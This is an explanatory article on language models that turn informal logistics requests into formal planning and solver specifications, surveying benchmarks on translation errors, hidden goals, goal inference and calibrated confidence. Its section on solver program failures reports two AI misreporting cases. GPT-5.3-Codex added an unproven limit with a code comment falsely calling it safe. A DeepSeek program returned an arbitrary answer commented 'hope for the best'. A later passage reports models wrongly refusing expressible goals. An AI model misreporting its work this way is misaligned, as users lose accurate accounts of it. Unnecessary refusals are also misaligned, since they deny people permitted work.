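Saraiva and Kirste used a program to translate PDDL problems into English requests. Their Logistics requests begin "As initial conditions I have that", give the position of every package and vehicle, and then list the desired positions under the same identifiers. Even a request for three packages in one city reads like an inventory. The Rovers requests are a little more natural, but they also specify every route, cost and camera.

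Rosa and colleagues obtained the AutoPlanBench descriptions in a similar way, by filling templates with facts from the reference file, so the language model had to recover the file that the English came from. Their descriptions of problems with time and numbers follow the file somewhat less closely. In one, the soil is at "the far waypoint wp2, not the intermediate marker". This wording gives the model a detail to ignore, but it still uses the file's name for the place.

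A coordinator preparing for a storm would write "the medical stuff at Alder" and expect the system to find the right twelve pallets. Both groups of researchers say they still need to test informal and incomplete language. The high scores are good evidence that current models can convert explicit statements into formal ones, but they can't show how often the same models would extract the right goal from a hurried message.

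### What goes wrong in the specification

The errors in these tests, and a few that the tests barely touch, have different consequences for the person waiting for a plan.

A planner treats any fact missing from the initial state as false. If the language model omits a road, the planner can't use it and may return a longer route or no plan at all. In one of Saraiva and Kirste's Rovers problems, Qwen recorded the connection between waypoints 0 and 15 as a connection between waypoints 0 and 1. It copied the costs correctly but replaced a real route with a false one. In another, GPT-OSS gave a camera a low-resolution mode it didn't have, so a planner could have scheduled a photograph the camera couldn't take.

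False additions are more worrying than omissions because they let the planner rely on things that don't exist, and they were also more frequent. Of the 22 faulty problems in the appendix, 18 contained something extra and 9 lacked something. Three of the four Logistics errors put a package in the wrong place, which is both an addition and an omission. Qwen, for instance, placed package 18 in the wrong city, so a plan would send a vehicle to collect a package that wasn't there.

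Some wrong files still led to plans that worked. Only 2 of Qwen's 6 errors and 12 of GPT-OSS's produced a plan that was invalid for the reference problem. But Saraiva and Kirste didn't measure plan cost, so their test wouldn't detect an error, such as a missing road, that left the plan valid but raised its cost.

A model can also leave out the objective. In a Rovers problem from Rosa and colleagues, the request was to sample the soil at a waypoint, send the data to the lander and "minimize the recharge counter". GPT-4.1-mini set the counter to zero at the start and wrote the correct goal about the soil data, but it didn't tell the planner to minimise anything. The planner could then choose a plan with any number of recharges, and the file still passed every check, including the critic. Saraiva and Kirste's Rovers requests also ended with an instruction to minimise cost, and neither of their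 models lost it, but the wording was identical each time and the instruction had its own sentence.

A constraint can also apply at the wrong level. Suppose, hypothetically, that Birch can handle 20 pallets a day and the coordinator is planning a week's deliveries. If x₁ to x₇ are the numbers arriving each day, the right constraints are:

x₁ ≤ 20, x₂ ≤ 20, …, x₇ ≤ 20

A language model that treats the limit as a weekly total would write:

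x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇ ≤ 140

Every schedule that meets the daily limit also meets the weekly one, but the weekly limit would allow 90 pallets on Monday. The extracted model is therefore too loose, and a solver will exceed the daily limit whenever bunching the deliveries saves money. Making a limit too strict, such as by applying a limit of five pallets per lorry to the whole fleet, is more likely to leave the problem without a solution, which the user would at least notice.

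In mathematical programs, a variable can take fractional values unless it is declared a whole number. Suppose 12 pallets must be moved by lorries that carry 5 each, at a price of 900 per trip. With n trips, the problem is to minimise 900n subject to 5n ≥ 12. If the language model doesn't declare n a whole number, the solver returns 2.4 trips at a cost of 2,160, when the correct answer is 3 trips at 2,700. Anybody who sees "2.4 trips" will know that something is wrong. But the error can go unnoticed if the screen shows only the total cost, or if software rounds 2.4 down to 2. The budget is then too low, and two pallets stay at Alder. The error rates that Wang, Song and colleagues report for OR-Tools programs don't cover this error, because the solver behind those programs, CP-SAT, works only with whole-number variables.

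Omitted deadlines are the hardest of these errors to find in published tests. Wang, Song and colleagues tested three language models on a delivery-round problem in which the traveller must reach each stop within a set time window. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a program whose answers the reference rejected on 28 sets of data, which the researchers attribute to a constraint dropped from the description. They don't name the constraint, but it was probably the time windows. The other two models had no such rejections on this problem.

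### How solver programs fail without warning

Wang, Song and colleagues also examined why programs return confident wrong answers. They had three language models (GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) write programs for the 100 problems in three forms. One form was ordinary Python with no solver, and the other two used CP-SAT through either Python or MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints. The researchers ran the programs on 2,565 sets of data and checked each answer against a reference.

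With CP-SAT called from Python, GPT-5.3-Codex's programs returned an answer in 79% of cases and a correct one in 70%, so about one answer in nine was wrong. About one in eight of Gemini's answers was wrong, and about one in six of DeepSeek's. MiniZinc programs answered less often, but their answers were more reliable, with about 7.5% wrong for the two stronger models. Most of the cases without an answer were timeouts, which delay users but don't mislead them.

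To find the causes, the researchers read the code for the twelve problems with the most rejected answers in the version that called CP-SAT from Python. These problems accounted for 750 of the 837 answers that were impossible under the reference model. The researchers traced all 750 to the translation from English and sorted them into four mechanisms. A fifth mechanism occurs only when the language model writes its own search.

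In the first, found in 16% of the audited answers, the system treats a request as a familiar problem too soon and adds the constraints that usually come with that problem, as with the needless tour in the purchasing problem. Likewise, a coordinator who wants a van to visit only the clinics that are short of supplies could receive a round trip through every clinic.

The largest share of errors, 38%, came from constraints that the language model dropped from a long description. The descriptions list between four and ten constraints, some buried in prose or in the notes on input and output. On one of these problems, a puzzle about placing coins on a grid, all three language models failed on 25 cases each. Wang, Song and colleagues take such shared failures as a sign that something in the problem statement causes them, rather than a weakness of a particular model.

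Mismatched output conventions made up another 36%. The unmatched pairs in the kidney exchange problem are one example. In a problem about equipping racks, the program had to mark unused racks, but the description didn't say which value the checker would accept. The same problem arises with a delivery route if nobody has specified whether the list of stops should include the depot once or twice. In a company, this error would appear where the solver passes its output to other software, and the plan itself might still be good.

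The last 10% involved special values in the input. In a problem about moving through a map with limited fuel, a 0 meant that the move used no fuel. GPT-5.3-Codex took it to mean that no connection existed and excluded all those moves. The reverse mistake would be worse in logistics. If a freight table uses 0 for "no service" and the language model reads it as a price, the solver will treat the unserved routes as free and send everything along them.

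Only the first two mechanisms are failures to translate what the text says. The other two, which together account for 46% of the audited answers, arise where the description leaves a convention unstated, so even these formal problem statements were less complete than they looked. A company could prevent many such errors by documenting its data formats once, which is much easier than making every request complete.

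The fifth mechanism occurs when the language model writes the search procedure itself. For a puzzle about packing squares into a larger square, GPT-5.3-Codex's program stopped searching on large cases and returned an invalid answer with every square in the same corner. A DeepSeek program for a chess problem ran out of attempts and returned the squares of the board in order, with a comment in the code to "hope for the best". The researchers estimate that such faults caused about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, 51% of DeepSeek's and 29% of Gemini's. Using a solver removes this class of error, because a solver reports when it has found no solution, but it does not fix translation errors.

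In a second version of the experiment, the prompt also told the language models to make their programs efficient, and some of the errors returned. DeepSeek's success rate with CP-SAT in Python fell from 44% to 37%, while the other two models' rates changed little on average. The prompt had encouraged tight bounds, and on one problem GPT-5.3-Codex added an unproven upper limit to a quantity, with a comment wrongly claiming that the limit was safe. The proportion of correct answers on that problem fell from 100% to 43%. Wang, Song and colleagues conclude that the language model should state the problem and leave the search to the solver.

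### Goals that the domain model cannot express

A clear request can still be impossible to translate. If the domain model doesn't record arrival times, no PDDL goal can state that the pallets must arrive before 18:00, however plainly the coordinator writes the request. The language model should report that it can't express the deadline. A language model that always tries to produce some goal is likely to write one about Cedar and leave out the deadline.

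*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested language models on 90 goals, half of which were impossible to express in the domain model provided. The researchers collected the goals from fellow employees of Filuta AI, a company that uses planners to test video games. More than half the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and hadn't seen the domain models, so the wording is closer to real use than in the other benchmarks. Four of the eight domains were standard ones from planning competitions, and the other four imitated video games. The language models wrote only the goal, since the initial state can come from the game itself.

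Balyo and colleagues told the model in the prompt that a goal might be inexpressible and gave four possible reasons: the goal might lie outside what this kind of planning can represent, the domain might lack the necessary predicates, the necessary objects might not exist, or the request might be too ambiguous. In any of these cases, the model was to begin its answer with "Goal cannot be expressed". They added examples of such reasons after an earlier prompt had led the model to invent many goals. They also replaced the full initial state in the prompt with only the names and types of the objects, because accuracy had dropped on problems with long lists of facts.

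Six models from 2025, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered between 92% and 96% of the requests correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, inventing two goals across the 45 inexpressible requests, and GPT-4.1 did worst, inventing four. The other four models invented three each. Each model also wrongly declared between zero and three expressible goals impossible.

The published rates imply that the six models gave about 33 wrong answers in total. In 18 of these, a model wrote a goal for a request that had no correct translation. Another nine were unnecessary refusals, and one had invalid syntax. In the remaining five or so cases, out of 270, a model wrote a well-formed but wrong goal for a request that the domain could express. That is impressively few, given that the requests were informal sentences by people who didn't know the formal language. The results also suggest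 that a capable model is more likely to go wrong by translating a request it should have declined than by mistranslating one it could handle.

In their benchmark, Balyo and colleagues counted a refusal as correct whenever the model declared the goal inexpressible. They did not check its explanation, so a model could refuse for the wrong reason and still get credit. They also made half the requests inexpressible, but the proportion in practice will depend on how much of the business the domain model covers. If it covers routes and prices but not arrival times, every request with a deadline is inexpressible. At the rates in this test, between 4% and 9% of those requests would produce a goal anyway, and the planner could not distinguish it from a correct one.

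## Requests that leave goals unsaid

People rarely spell out every condition when they ask for something. The philosopher Paul Grice described this habit in his maxim of quantity, under which speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 400 requests for help, applies the idea to people in difficult circumstances. A refugee without papers may ask how to treat a burn without mentioning their legal status, because living with its restrictions is part of everyday life. Anyone who assumes this person has every option may recommend one they can't use. Sometimes the wording contains a clue, such as an elaborate workaround for a simple problem, which suggests that the simple solution isn't available.

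A relief coordinator writing to a planning system tends to leave some goals unsaid. The extracted goal can then match the request word for word and still omit a *hidden goal*, something the coordinator wants but has never told the system.

### What a request can leave out

The hypothetical requests below are all variants of the one about moving medical pallets from Alder to Cedar.

| Kind of gap | Request | What the system doesn't know |
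|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Get the twelve pallets to Cedar by six." | Whether "six" means 06:00 or 18:00 |
| Missing value | "Get some of the medical pallets to Cedar by 18:00." | How many pallets to send |
| Tacit constraint | "Get the twelve pallets to Cedar by 18:00, as cheaply as you can." | The medicines must stay cold, which the coordinator thinks is obvious |
| False belief about the system | "Send the twelve pallets to Cedar by 18:00 on whatever is free." | The coordinator thinks all the vehicles are refrigerated, but some are ordinary lorries |
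| Change during a conversation | "Twelve pallets to Cedar by 18:00." Ten minutes later: "They've moved the patients to Elm." | The pallets should now go to Elm |

A missing number should be easy to notice, because the planner needs an exact quantity and can't use "some pallets". But the language model may make up a number to complete the specification. Ambiguity is harder to detect. If a request says "six o'clock", 06:00 and 18:00 both produce a complete specification, and the planner will accept either.

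The tacit constraint and the false belief could both end with medicines in a warm lorry, but they call for different questions. A coordinator who takes refrigeration for granted might remember to mention it if the system asked about special requirements, but one who believes that every vehicle is refrigerated would honestly answer that there were none. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) explains why such general questions fail. A person who orders tea wouldn't think to specify that it must contain water, because they can't imagine anyone making it without, but they could say whether they would mind if asked directly. Similarly, the system would have to ask the coordinator whether an unrefrigerated lorry was acceptable.

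Better translation doesn't fix any of these problems, because even a perfect translator produces only a faithful specification, one that matches what the request states. "By six" has two faithful specifications, and the wording doesn't show which is intended. The request with the tacit constraint has only one faithful specification, and it leaves out refrigeration. To do better, the system needs information from outside the request, such as company records, the coordinator's other actions, general knowledge or the answer to a clarifying question.

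### Filling gaps with common sense

Language models know a lot about what people usually want, and this knowledge can help them meet needs that a request leaves unsaid. *AURA*, a 2026 project on assistants that infer what their users need, includes a test of 100 questions whose wording hides the real need, such as asking where X is in order to find out whether X is available. An assistant that answered literally scored 0.22 out of 1 for meeting the hidden need. An assistant that could reason and look things up scored 0.73, and one that also explicitly inferred the person's intent scored 0.80. A language model graded the answers. The extra benefit of inferring intent almost disappeared when the researchers removed the worked examples.

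Models still miss many unstated conditions. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models simple requests in a simulated world of phone apps and services, where the models could find the relevant facts by exploring. For example, a model asked to "delete old documents to free up space" should keep active projects and files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every condition in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The failure rate for everyday requests is probably lower, because the study included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

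A language model's common sense helps most when records support it. If the inventory lists the medicines as needing storage between 2 and 8 °C, the model should add refrigeration to the goal, and few coordinators would object. Common sense does harm when the model adds a condition just because similar requests usually have one. For example, a model that assumed urgent medicines always go by air would choose the direct flight over the Elm route, which is cheaper and also arrives in time.

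The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. Checking for a backup before deleting a file takes a few seconds, whereas a file deleted without a backup can't be recovered. A system can therefore reasonably add an easy precaution on weak evidence, but it should have better evidence before adding a condition that rules out most of the available plans.

### A definition of a misaligned goal

Mechergui and Sreedharan's paper also defines what it means for a stated goal to be misaligned, and Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, apply the definition to language models. Let Gᴴ be the goal that the person states and G* everything they want. Let T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) be the state that results when the system carries out the action sequence π from its initial state Iᴿ, using the actions in its domain Dᴿ. The stated goal is misaligned if there is at least one π for which

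T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G*

A stated goal is misaligned if some plan achieves it without achieving everything the person wants. Suppose the coordinator asks only for the pallets to be at Cedar but also wants them to stay cold. An ordinary lorry would get them there without keeping them cold, so the goal is misaligned even if the planner happens to choose a refrigerated lorry.

The same request would not be misaligned if the domain model contained only refrigerated vehicles. Adding ordinary lorries to the model could therefore make a company's requests unsafe, even if the same wording had worked for years.

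The definition assumes an accurate domain model. It also treats a goal as a set of facts about the final state, so a condition on the whole journey must be restated as a fact that the planner can check at the end, such as "the medicines never got warm". Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that planning researchers already have methods for this conversion.

A person's own idea of how to do a job can reveal hidden goals. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a user asks a household robot for tea, and the cheapest plan uses some poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. The user has a different plan in mind, in which the robot climbs a ladder and fetches the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but the plan still shows which leaves the user expects. If the system knows the user's beliefs, it can simulate the user's plan πᴴ and list every fact that the user expects to be true at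 the end. The full goal then lies between the stated goal and that list:

Gᴴ ⊆ G* ⊆ T(πᴴ, Iᴴ, Dᴴ)

Here Iᴴ and Dᴴ are the initial state and the domain as the user imagines them. The list may include facts the user doesn't care about, such as the use of the ladder. But if the system can achieve the whole list, it satisfies the hidden goals without having to identify them. This happened in 13 of Mechergui and Sreedharan's 25 test problems, including two of the five from a logistics domain. In each of the other three logistics problems, their program had to ask roughly ten of the 12 or so possible questions. The tests gave the program full access to the user's beliefs, which a real system would have to estimate.

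### Recovering goals removed at random

Sikes and Sreedharan asked whether language models could recover hidden goals from the same kind of evidence. In their example, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's current account and triggers overdraft fees.

The tests used 500 generated problems, 100 in each of five standard planning domains: Blocksworld, Rovers, Driverlog (lorries and their drivers), Satellite (observations from space) and Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches). Each problem had between two and six goals, and a program removed at least one at random from the version given to the system. On average, the imaginary person wanted four things, or five in Satellite, but had asked for only two. The program also added two to four false facts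 to the person's beliefs about the starting situation, so that the person expected a shorter plan than was possible.

Each language model received the person's expected plan, the true starting situation, the person's mistaken view of that situation and the incomplete goal. The model had to list everything the person wanted, and an answer was fully correct only if it included every goal and nothing else. The four models were fairly small open ones, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the Llama runs and many of the Mistral runs didn't finish, so the main results cover Gemma and Qwen in all five domains and Mistral only in Blocksworld.

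None of the models asked a question in the first experiment, but this is limited evidence that they wouldn't ask in other settings, because the prompt asked for a final answer and nobody was there to reply. With the first version of the prompt, the proportion of fully correct answers ranged from 3% for Mistral in Blocksworld to 52% for Qwen in Rovers. With a second version, the lowest proportion was 1%. The models found between 30% and 75% of the hidden goals under the first prompt, but one missing or extra goal made an answer wrong. For example, Qwen found 55% of the hidden goals in Satellite but got only 12% of the problems fully right.

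In the second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told Gemma, Qwen and Mistral to write questions first. On average, Gemma wrote two per problem, Qwen four and Mistral six. Most of the questions were about mismatches between the plan and the stated goal. One question was whether the person wanted an image of a certain objective, given that the plan included calibrating for it. Another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, played the person and answered the questions using the complete list of goals. The model that wrote the questions then read the answers and listed the goals again. The table compares the first prompt with the same prompt plus the answers.

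| Model and domain | Fully correct, no questions | Fully correct, with questions | Added unwanted goals, no questions | Added unwanted goals, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| Gemma, Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 19% | 39% |
| Gemma, Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 7% | 23% |
| Gemma, Rovers | 22% | 21% | 22% | 44% |
| Gemma, Satellite | 4% | 8% | 17% | 21% |
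| Qwen, Blocksworld | 19% | 27% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen, Childsnack | 24% | 13% | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen, Driverlog | 39% | 31% | 7% | 41% |
| Qwen, Rovers | 52% | 37% | 5% | 34% |
| Qwen, Satellite | 12% | 11% | 5% | 19% |
| Mistral, Blocksworld | 3% | 7% | 82% | 88% |

Gemma improved a lot in Blocksworld but hardly at all elsewhere. The answers helped it find more hidden goals in every domain (60% in Rovers, up from 48%), but it also added unwanted goals more often, which cancelled most of the gain. Qwen got worse in four of the five domains, including Rovers, where it solved about ten fewer problems out of roughly 65.

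An unwanted goal might lead the planner to send pallets to a town that doesn't need them. A developer who measured only how many hidden goals a model found would think the questions had helped Gemma in every domain.

Questions looked more helpful with the second version of the prompt. They raised Gemma's average across the five domains from about 12% to 27%, but Qwen's only from 23% to 24%. Gemma gained more partly because this prompt had worked less well without questions. Qwen's best average, 29%, came from the first prompt without questions. Sikes and Sreedharan conclude that questions can help a lot under some conditions but don't always help.

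It is hard to know how far these results apply to real users, because a language model stood in for the person. DeepSeek often listed the goals outright, which left the other model with little to infer. It sometimes introduced false information, or said that there were no goals beyond those already listed, apparently without taking into account that the other model couldn't see the list. Sikes and Sreedharan didn't measure how often each of these happened. The two experiments also don't cover exactly the same problems, because some runs didn't finish, so differences of a few percentage points may mean nothing.

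The test also differs from ordinary requests because it removes goals at random. A coordinator leaves out refrigeration because it seems obvious, and a language model may be able to guess it for the same reason. In Blocksworld, common sense was little help because nothing makes it obvious that one numbered block belongs on another. The test was easier than real life in one way, because the models could read a file containing the person's beliefs. Larger models might do better on the same problems, but Sikes and Sreedharan have left testing paid models for future work.

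### Keeping several goals in play

The models in these experiments had to commit to a single list of goals. A system can instead keep several candidate goals, give each a probability and revise the probabilities as evidence arrives. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, do this with Bayes' rule:

P(g | u) = P(u | g) P(g) / Σ P(u | ĝ) P(ĝ)

Here *g* is a candidate goal and *u* is what the person said. P(g) is the probability of the goal before the person spoke, and P(u | g) is the probability that someone with that goal would say *u*. The denominator sums over all candidate goals ĝ so that the final probabilities add up to 1.

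Suppose a storm is forecast and the coordinator writes, "Get the medical pallets to Cedar and keep the cost down." Goal A is to deliver them by 18:00 at the lowest cost, and goal B is to deliver them at any time at the lowest cost. Because of the forecast, the system starts by giving A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Most people with a deadline would mention it, so we can suppose that 10% of people with goal A would write this message, compared with 40% of people with goal B. Then:

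```
A:  0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
B:  0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
P(A | message) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.16) = 27%
```

Now the coordinator books a crew to unload at Cedar until 18:00. If half the people with goal A would do that, but only 5% of those with goal B, the system multiplies again:

```
A:  0.06 × 0.5  = 0.03
B:  0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008
P(A | message and booking) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.008) = 79%
```

The system can use these probabilities without deciding which goal is right. The Elm route costs 15,000 more than the Birch route, but it arrives before the storm. After the booking, Elm is the better choice on average if missing the deadline would cause more than 19,000 in damage (15,000 ÷ 0.79). Before the booking, the threshold was 55,000.

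No survey records what people with each goal would write, so Ma and colleagues estimate P(u | g) by having a language model role-play a person who wants *g* and reading off the probability it assigns to the user's words. "I'd like something sweet" is more likely from a model playing someone who wants cocoa than from one playing someone who wants noodles. The system also has the model play a person with no particular goal. If the user's words are most probable under this role, as "I'd like something refreshing" would be, the system looks for new candidate goals.

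When the constraint is unstated, the method depends heavily on the initial probabilities. If coordinators almost never mention refrigeration, whether or not they need it, a message that omits it is about equally likely in both cases, so the probabilities hardly change. The system could even wrongly treat the omission as evidence that refrigeration doesn't matter.

Ma and colleagues tested their system on grocery shopping and simulated household tasks, with a language model playing the user. Human raters preferred its results to those of a version that tracked goals without Bayesian inference. But they did not rate its results significantly better than those of a simpler system that only read the whole conversation, so the evidence that the added complexity helps is modest.

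*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer benefit from combining words with actions. In the main test, a person heads for one of four gems in a grid with locked doors, then asks an assistant for help. "Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous when there are three red keys. For each gem, the system works out plans that the person and the assistant might follow together, then calculates how likely the person's movements and words would be under those plans.

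Given both a person's words and actions, the system assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from words alone and 0.31 from actions alone. The figure for human participants was 0.67. The system could also complete partial instructions. When a person asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, it fetched both. When it couldn't tell which of two gems the person wanted, it unlocked the door that led to both.

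Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could list every possible goal because one test had only four gems and the household test only 6 to 12 tasks. They acknowledge that this approach fails when there are too many goals, plans and commands to list. A coordinator could want almost anything, so the system first has to generate the right candidate goal. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a study of how people guess one another's goals, identifies the same difficulty. Faster inference doesn't explain where plausible goals come from.

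*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of ranking candidate answers in a small test of 30 multiple-choice questions. The best method showed a language model many pairs of candidates and asked which in each pair was more likely. It was right every time when the correct answer was guaranteed to be among the candidates, but only 33% of the time when a language model had to generate them. None of the other methods did much better in the second case. Likewise, if no candidate goal for the pallets mentions temperature, the system won't discover that the medicines must stay cold, however often it updates its probabilities.

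### When the goal changes during a conversation

Bayes' rule in its simplest form assumes that the person has one fixed goal. Ma and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and let the set of candidate goals grow and shrink. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", decide on a vanilla cake for 12 and then rule out dairy after the assistant asks a question. The new conditions join the set, and goals leave it once the assistant has achieved them.

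Restating the current goal before planning is a simpler remedy. *RECAP* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test it, made up of 750 conversations that language models wrote and people checked. In one example, the user asks for an Italian restaurant, the assistant asks whether they want pasta or pizza, and the user decides on Mexican food instead. A planner that read the raw conversation still planned searches for pizza and pasta, which only the assistant had mentioned. In another, the user wanted to book a flight and get information about hotels, but the planner booked a hotel as well. A similar mistake with the pallets would send a lorry to Cedar after the patients had moved to Elm.

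Mitra and colleagues gave the same planner, GPT-4o, three versions of each conversation: the raw text, an ordinary summary, and a rewrite by a language model told to find the user's latest goals and ignore irrelevant remarks. Human annotators compared the plans in pairs. When the user had changed their mind, plans from the targeted rewrite won 50% of their comparisons and lost 5%, with the rest tied. Plans from the ordinary summary won 2% and lost 50%, which was worse than plans from the raw text. The instructions for the rewrite matter because an ordinary summary can apparently mix old goals with new ones.

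The benefit was larger in longer conversations. In a separate set of 70 dialogues, annotators preferred the plan from the targeted rewrite in 50% of the short ones and 63% of the long ones.

Rewriting helped much less when the request was incomplete. The targeted rewrite won 17.5% of those comparisons, slightly fewer than the ordinary summary's 20%, and 75% were ties. Mitra and colleagues suspect that it added unwanted assumptions, which is plausible because the model was instructed to make reasonable ones. But the percentages imply only about 40 comparisons for each version, so the gap is a single comparison, and the targeted rewrite also lost slightly less often. The annotators also had only the conversation from which to judge what the user wanted. If a rewrite had correctly guessed that the medicines must stay cold, they could not have known that the guess was correct.

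## Confidence in an extracted goal

The system in the earlier example put the probability of an unstated deadline at 79% after the coordinator booked an unloading crew. The inputs to that calculation were invented. A real system can also attach a number to each goal it extracts, but the number is useful only if the coordinator knows how much to trust it.

A system has *calibrated confidence* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the goals to which it gives a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be correct, and the same should hold for any other value *p*:

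P(goal is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

A useful confidence score must be calibrated and also lower for wrong goals than for right ones. A system that gets 80% of goals right and assigns 80% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the coordinator decide which goals to check. Developers usually set an *acceptance threshold*, the confidence below which the system asks the user instead of planning. If the scores separate right goals from wrong ones, the system asks about the goals most likely to be wrong, and if they are also calibrated, developers can estimate how many wrong goals it will accept.

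Developers test confidence scores on examples where a person has labelled the correct goal, so a well-calibrated system can still be confident about a goal that is missing a condition the labeller didn't know about.

### Where the scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The natural way to score a whole goal is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) found that the product was a poor guide because it depends heavily on the goal's length.

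When confidence is the product of token probabilities, omitting a requirement can raise it because the goal becomes shorter. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.97. A goal of 30 tokens that includes the 18:00 deadline for the pallets scores 0.97³⁰ = 0.40, while a goal of 20 tokens without the deadline scores 0.97²⁰ = 0.54. The system would be more confident in the second goal, even though following it would make the pallets late.

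Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the decision into a multiple-choice question. In their example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model lists possible actions, and the software gives each a letter and adds a last option for anything not listed. The model then has to choose a letter, and the software reads the probability of each one. Because every answer is a single token, differences in length no longer affect the probabilities.

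Not every provider reveals token probabilities. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge a robot's options because it made these probabilities available, although another part of their system ran on a newer Gemini model. Developers can instead ask any model to state its confidence. Yuan and colleagues found that the probabilities they got this way were much too high, especially when the instruction was ambiguous or the robot couldn't do what the person wanted, which are the cases where a warning would be most useful.

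A score can also measure how far a request is from known examples. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with two small neural networks. One has random, fixed settings, and the other learns to copy its outputs on known tasks. The copy is less accurate for unfamiliar tasks, so the gap between the two outputs shows how unusual a task is. But distance can't reveal every kind of doubt, because a familiar request can still be ambiguous. Even if the known examples include hundreds of requests for delivery "by six", a system may be unable to tell whether a new one means morning or evening.

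Yin and colleagues compared several confidence scores on robot tasks in a kitchen and on a simulated tabletop. They calculated each score's rank correlation with the success of the robot's plans. A correlation of 1 would mean that plans with higher confidence always did better, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Score | Kitchen | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 0.22 | 0.33 |
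| Self-reported, after step-by-step reasoning | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Token probability of a multiple-choice answer | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Yes-or-no question about ambiguity | 0.43 | not tested |
| Networks trained to predict clarity and success | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| The same networks plus distance from known tasks | 0.45 | 0.64 |

Token probabilities were a better measure of confidence in an extracted goal than self-reported confidence in the kitchen setting, but not in the tabletop setting. In the kitchen setting, asking a language model whether the instruction was clear enough to identify one object and one destination worked better than either measure. Also measuring distance from known tasks helped slightly in both settings.

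The trained networks did best, but they had learned from labelled examples of similar tasks. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to retrain them for each new set of tasks, and that their scores aren't calibrated. A strong correlation doesn't guarantee calibration, because a system could give 99% confidence to its good plans and 97% to its bad ones and still rank them perfectly.

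### From a score to a set of answers

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to get a guarantee from a score that isn't calibrated. Conformal prediction replaces the single best answer with a set of answers just large enough to contain the right one as often as the developer wants. Ren and colleagues applied the method to robots that plan with language models.

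Suppose a logistics company wants the set to contain the correct reading of a request 90% of the time. It collects 99 past requests, and an expert marks the correct reading of each. For every request, the language model gives a probability to each candidate reading, and the software calculates

s = 1 − (probability given to the correct reading)

A high *s* means that the model did badly on that request. The software sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and picks the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where *n* is the number of past requests, ε is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th value is 0.85, the system will keep every reading with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

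Now the coordinator types, "Get the twelve pallets to Cedar by six":

```
18:00 today       0.70   keep
06:00 tomorrow    0.22   keep
no deadline       0.05   drop
not listed        0.03   drop
```

Two readings remain, so the system prompts the user to say which is right. If the model had given 0.93 to 18:00, only that reading would have passed, and the system would have gone ahead without prompting the user.

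The guarantee comes from ranking the values of *s*. The new request also has a value, but nobody can calculate it yet because the correct reading is unknown. If the request comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the correct reading is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are useless, although the sets would then need to include nearly every possible reading to contain the correct one 90% of the time.

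Ren and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about finished tasks. If the set has more than one option, a person chooses between them, or stops the robot if none is right. For a task with several steps, the software uses the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. In their experiments, the robots needed 10 to 24% less help than with other methods.

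The proof assumes that people always answer correctly, so the guarantee doesn't cover a coordinator who picks the wrong option because of a false belief about the vehicles.

### What a 90% guarantee means

The guarantee is an average over similar requests, so it can hide poor results on the ones that matter most. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 10% are urgent, and the set contains the right reading for 95% of the routine requests but only 45% of the urgent ones. The overall figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee even though the set misses the right reading for more than half of the urgent requests. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic method tends to include the right answer more often than promised for easy groups and less often for hard ones. They describe an adaptive version, designed to avoid this, which adds answers from most to least probable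 until their total probability reaches a calibrated limit. In the robot tests by Yuan and colleagues, though, adaptive sets too often left out correct options when the instruction was ambiguous.

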